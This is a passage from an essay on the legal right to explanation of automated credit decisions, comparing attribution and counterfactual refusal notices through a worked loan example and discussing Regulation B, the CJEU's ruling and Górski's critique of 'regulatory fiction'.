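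The official commentary on Regulation B has a requirement similar to the CJEU's "actually applied". If a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons it gives must be factors that the system actually scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if it seems odd to the applicant, such as the age of her car. But it does not have to say how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is acceptable, even though she has to guess whether she has lived at her address for too short a time.

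In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, told lenders that the duty to give specific reasons applies however complex their algorithms are. The Bureau can withdraw this guidance, but the duty would remain because it comes from the Act and the regulation.

The commentary lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons and describes two acceptable methods. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed.

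### Two notices for one applicant

The loan applicant from the section on mathematical limits shows how much depends on such choices. Her bank approves a loan if

income + 2 × years in job − 0.5 × debt ≥ 50

with money in thousands of pounds. She earns 40, has been in her job for 2 years and owes 10, so she scores 39. Suppose that the average applicant earns 52, has been in the same job for 5 years and owes 16, which gives a score of 54. The bank could send her a notice based on attributions:

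> We have refused your application. You scored 39 and needed 50. Compared with our average applicant, your income lowered your score by 12 points, your time in your job lowered it by 6, and your debt raised it by 3.

Or it could send a counterfactual:

> We have refused your application. We would have approved it if your income had been £51,000 instead of £40,000 and everything else had been the same.

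Both notices are true. The attribution notice lists all three facts the bank used, including the surprising one that her debt counted in her favour because it is smaller than most people's. It does not state what would have been enough to get the loan. The counterfactual notice does, but she could read it without learning that the bank considered her time in the job.

The notices also help her find different mistakes. If the bank's records are wrong and she has really been in her job for 8 years, her correct score is 40 + 16 − 5 = 51, and she should have got the loan. The attribution notice would make her wonder why 8 years in one job had counted against her. The counterfactual notice mentions only her income, which is correct, so she would have no reason to look further.

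If the bank had instead recorded her income as £40,000 when she earned £52,000, she would see the mistake immediately in the counterfactual notice. She would learn from the attribution notice only that her income lowered her score, which might not surprise her. One extra line in either notice listing the income, years and debt the bank had on file would let her find both kinds of mistake.

If a loan applicant wants to contest a refusal, a notice listing how much each factor affected her score (an attribution notice) gives her more to argue about than one saying what would have changed the decision (a counterfactual notice). She could say, for example, that she changed jobs for a promotion and that this makes her more likely to repay. The counterfactual notice is easier to test. If it says she would have got the loan with an income of £51,000, an official can enter that income into the bank's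 model. If the model still refuses the loan, the notice was false. A single run can't test the claim that her income "lowered" her score by 12 points, because that number depends on a comparison with other people.

Under the American commentary, the bank could choose either of these groups for the comparison:

| Comparison group | Average income | Average years in job | Average debt | Points she falls short on income | Points she falls short on years in job |
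|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 52 | 5 | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 43 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 8 |

Her main problem is her income in the first row and her time in the job in the second, although the bank, the model and the applicant are the same in both. A bank that expected complaints about how it treats people who change jobs could choose the comparison with all applicants, which puts income at the top of the list.

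Alice would probably be better off with a counterfactual notice than an attribution notice. At the Old Boys' Club Bank, no improvement in her credit record would have got her the loan, so the bank could not write a true counterfactual notice without mentioning her gender. An attribution notice could list her credit record beside her gender. But if the bank kept gender fixed in its search, it would find no counterfactual and might tell her only that none was available, so a regulator would have to require the bank to include gender in the search.

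### The charge of regulatory fiction

Górski argues that technical explanations often lead to a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply with the rules but customers gain nothing. He writes that most explanation methods serve the engineers who build and repair models. In research he cites, including his own, lawyers received passages in which an AI system had marked the parts that mattered most for its classification. The lawyers were used to working with facts, evidence and arguments, and were unsure how to interpret the markings. Loan applicants are unlikely to find such output easier to understand than the lawyers did.

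Some courts have required companies to disclose very little. According to Górski, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in 2023 that a company had to disclose only the aggregate weights, which describe how much each factor counts across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. These weights can mislead the person who receives them. Income might carry half the weight overall, even though one applicant was refused because of her credit history. The CJEU's 2025 judgment requires an explanation of the result in the person's own case, so disclosing only aggregate weights would now be hard to defend.

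Górski wants companies to give a *justification* as well, containing the facts of the case, the legal and contractual rules that apply, and an argument that connects them. He compares this with a court, where a judge who relies on an expert cannot simply write that the expert has decided. A bank's justification might read: "After rent and bills you have £400 a month. The repayments would be £350. Our policy requires a margin of £100." An applicant could dispute each sentence, and she would know that a slightly smaller loan might be approved.

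The proposal's weakness is that, as in Alice's case, a justification need not be the cause of the decision. A bank that refused all women could send each a letter giving a respectable reason, such as a short time in her job, while lending to men to whom the same reason applied. Someone looking for the discrimination would have to compare how the bank treats men and women, or run its model with the gender changed, because it could not be found from the letters alone.

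A judge's reasons matter partly because a higher court can overturn the judgment if they are wrong. A bank's reasons could matter in the same way if it had to approve a loan whenever its stated reason proved false. Alice, who was refused a loan because she had supposedly been in her job only a short time, could then get the loan by proving that she had worked there for years, regardless of how the model had actually reached its decision. Without such a rule, the bank could drop the disproved reason and look for another. Górski's broad reading of the right to explanation includes both technical explanations and legal justification, and Alice's case shows why she would need both.

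SmarterArticles reports that a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most of the literature meant to connect explainable AI with the law fails to do so. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) attempts to make that connection. A legal expert sorted the Act's duties by who receives the explanation and what it must cover, and the researchers then ranked explanation methods by how well their properties fit those duties. They deliberately left out how a company words the results for its users, so a method could rank highly and still lead to letters that applicants misunderstand.

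SmarterArticles also describes an argument by three researchers in Germany that the most popular explanation methods cannot, because of their mathematics, show whether a decision was wrong. A simple case supports this for one kind of mistake. Suppose two loan applicants have identical entries on their forms, but only one would repay. The bank's model refuses both, so it is wrong about the one who would repay. Whether the model is a points score or a neural network, identical inputs give the same output and the same explanation, so the explanation cannot show which applicant the model has misjudged.

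The argument does not apply to every kind of mistake. An explanation can reveal that the bank used a false income or a factor that the law forbids, because a person can check these against her payslip or the law. Someone who knows the subject can also use an explanation to spot a bad rule, as the doctors did with the asthma rule. In all these cases, the explanation is useful only when combined with knowledge that is not in the model.

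### Reasons that are good enough for a challenge

The best defence of the law's approach is that a person can object to a decision without a full causal account of it. The CJEU based its reading of the GDPR on Article 22, which gives people the right to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it. They can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. If D&B had told CK that her address lowered her score, and the address was one she had left years ago, she could have asked for a correction without knowing anything else about the formula.

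This approach also divides the work sensibly, since CK needs a few plain sentences, while an authority or a court can examine the formula, the data and the trade secrets. Sending the same material to applicants would help few of them and expose the company's secrets. Similarly, the AI Act allows market surveillance authorities to obtain source code in some cases, as Górski notes.

A short explanation can be useful even if it is incomplete, but a false one would lead Alice to argue about the wrong thing when she appeals the decision. She might even be better off with no explanation, because she would still be looking for one.

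In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, automated risk assessments contributed to discrimination against families. Górski writes that officials relied on the results because the "computer said so" and they had no further insight into them. In the American case of *Loomis*, courts allowed the COMPAS risk score to remain secret, partly because the decision had a separate rationale. A defendant can appeal against such a rationale, but cannot learn from it whether the score was calculated correctly or how much it influenced the judge.

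Challenges also take a lot of time and effort compared with what people stand to gain. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, and her phone contract would have cost about 640 euros over that time. Few people would go to court for so long over such a sum. Those who do have usually received an obviously inadequate reply, so court records are a poor guide to how good companies' explanations usually are.

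Authorities could learn more by testing explanations than by waiting for complaints. An official could pick past refusals at random, enter the changes that each counterfactual notice describes, and see whether the company's model approves the application. If 5 per cent of a bank's notices were false, a random sample of 60 would include at least one false notice about 95 per cent of the time. The test would not detect a notice that is true but leaves out the most important reason, so the official would also have to change entries that the notice does not mention, beginning with gender.
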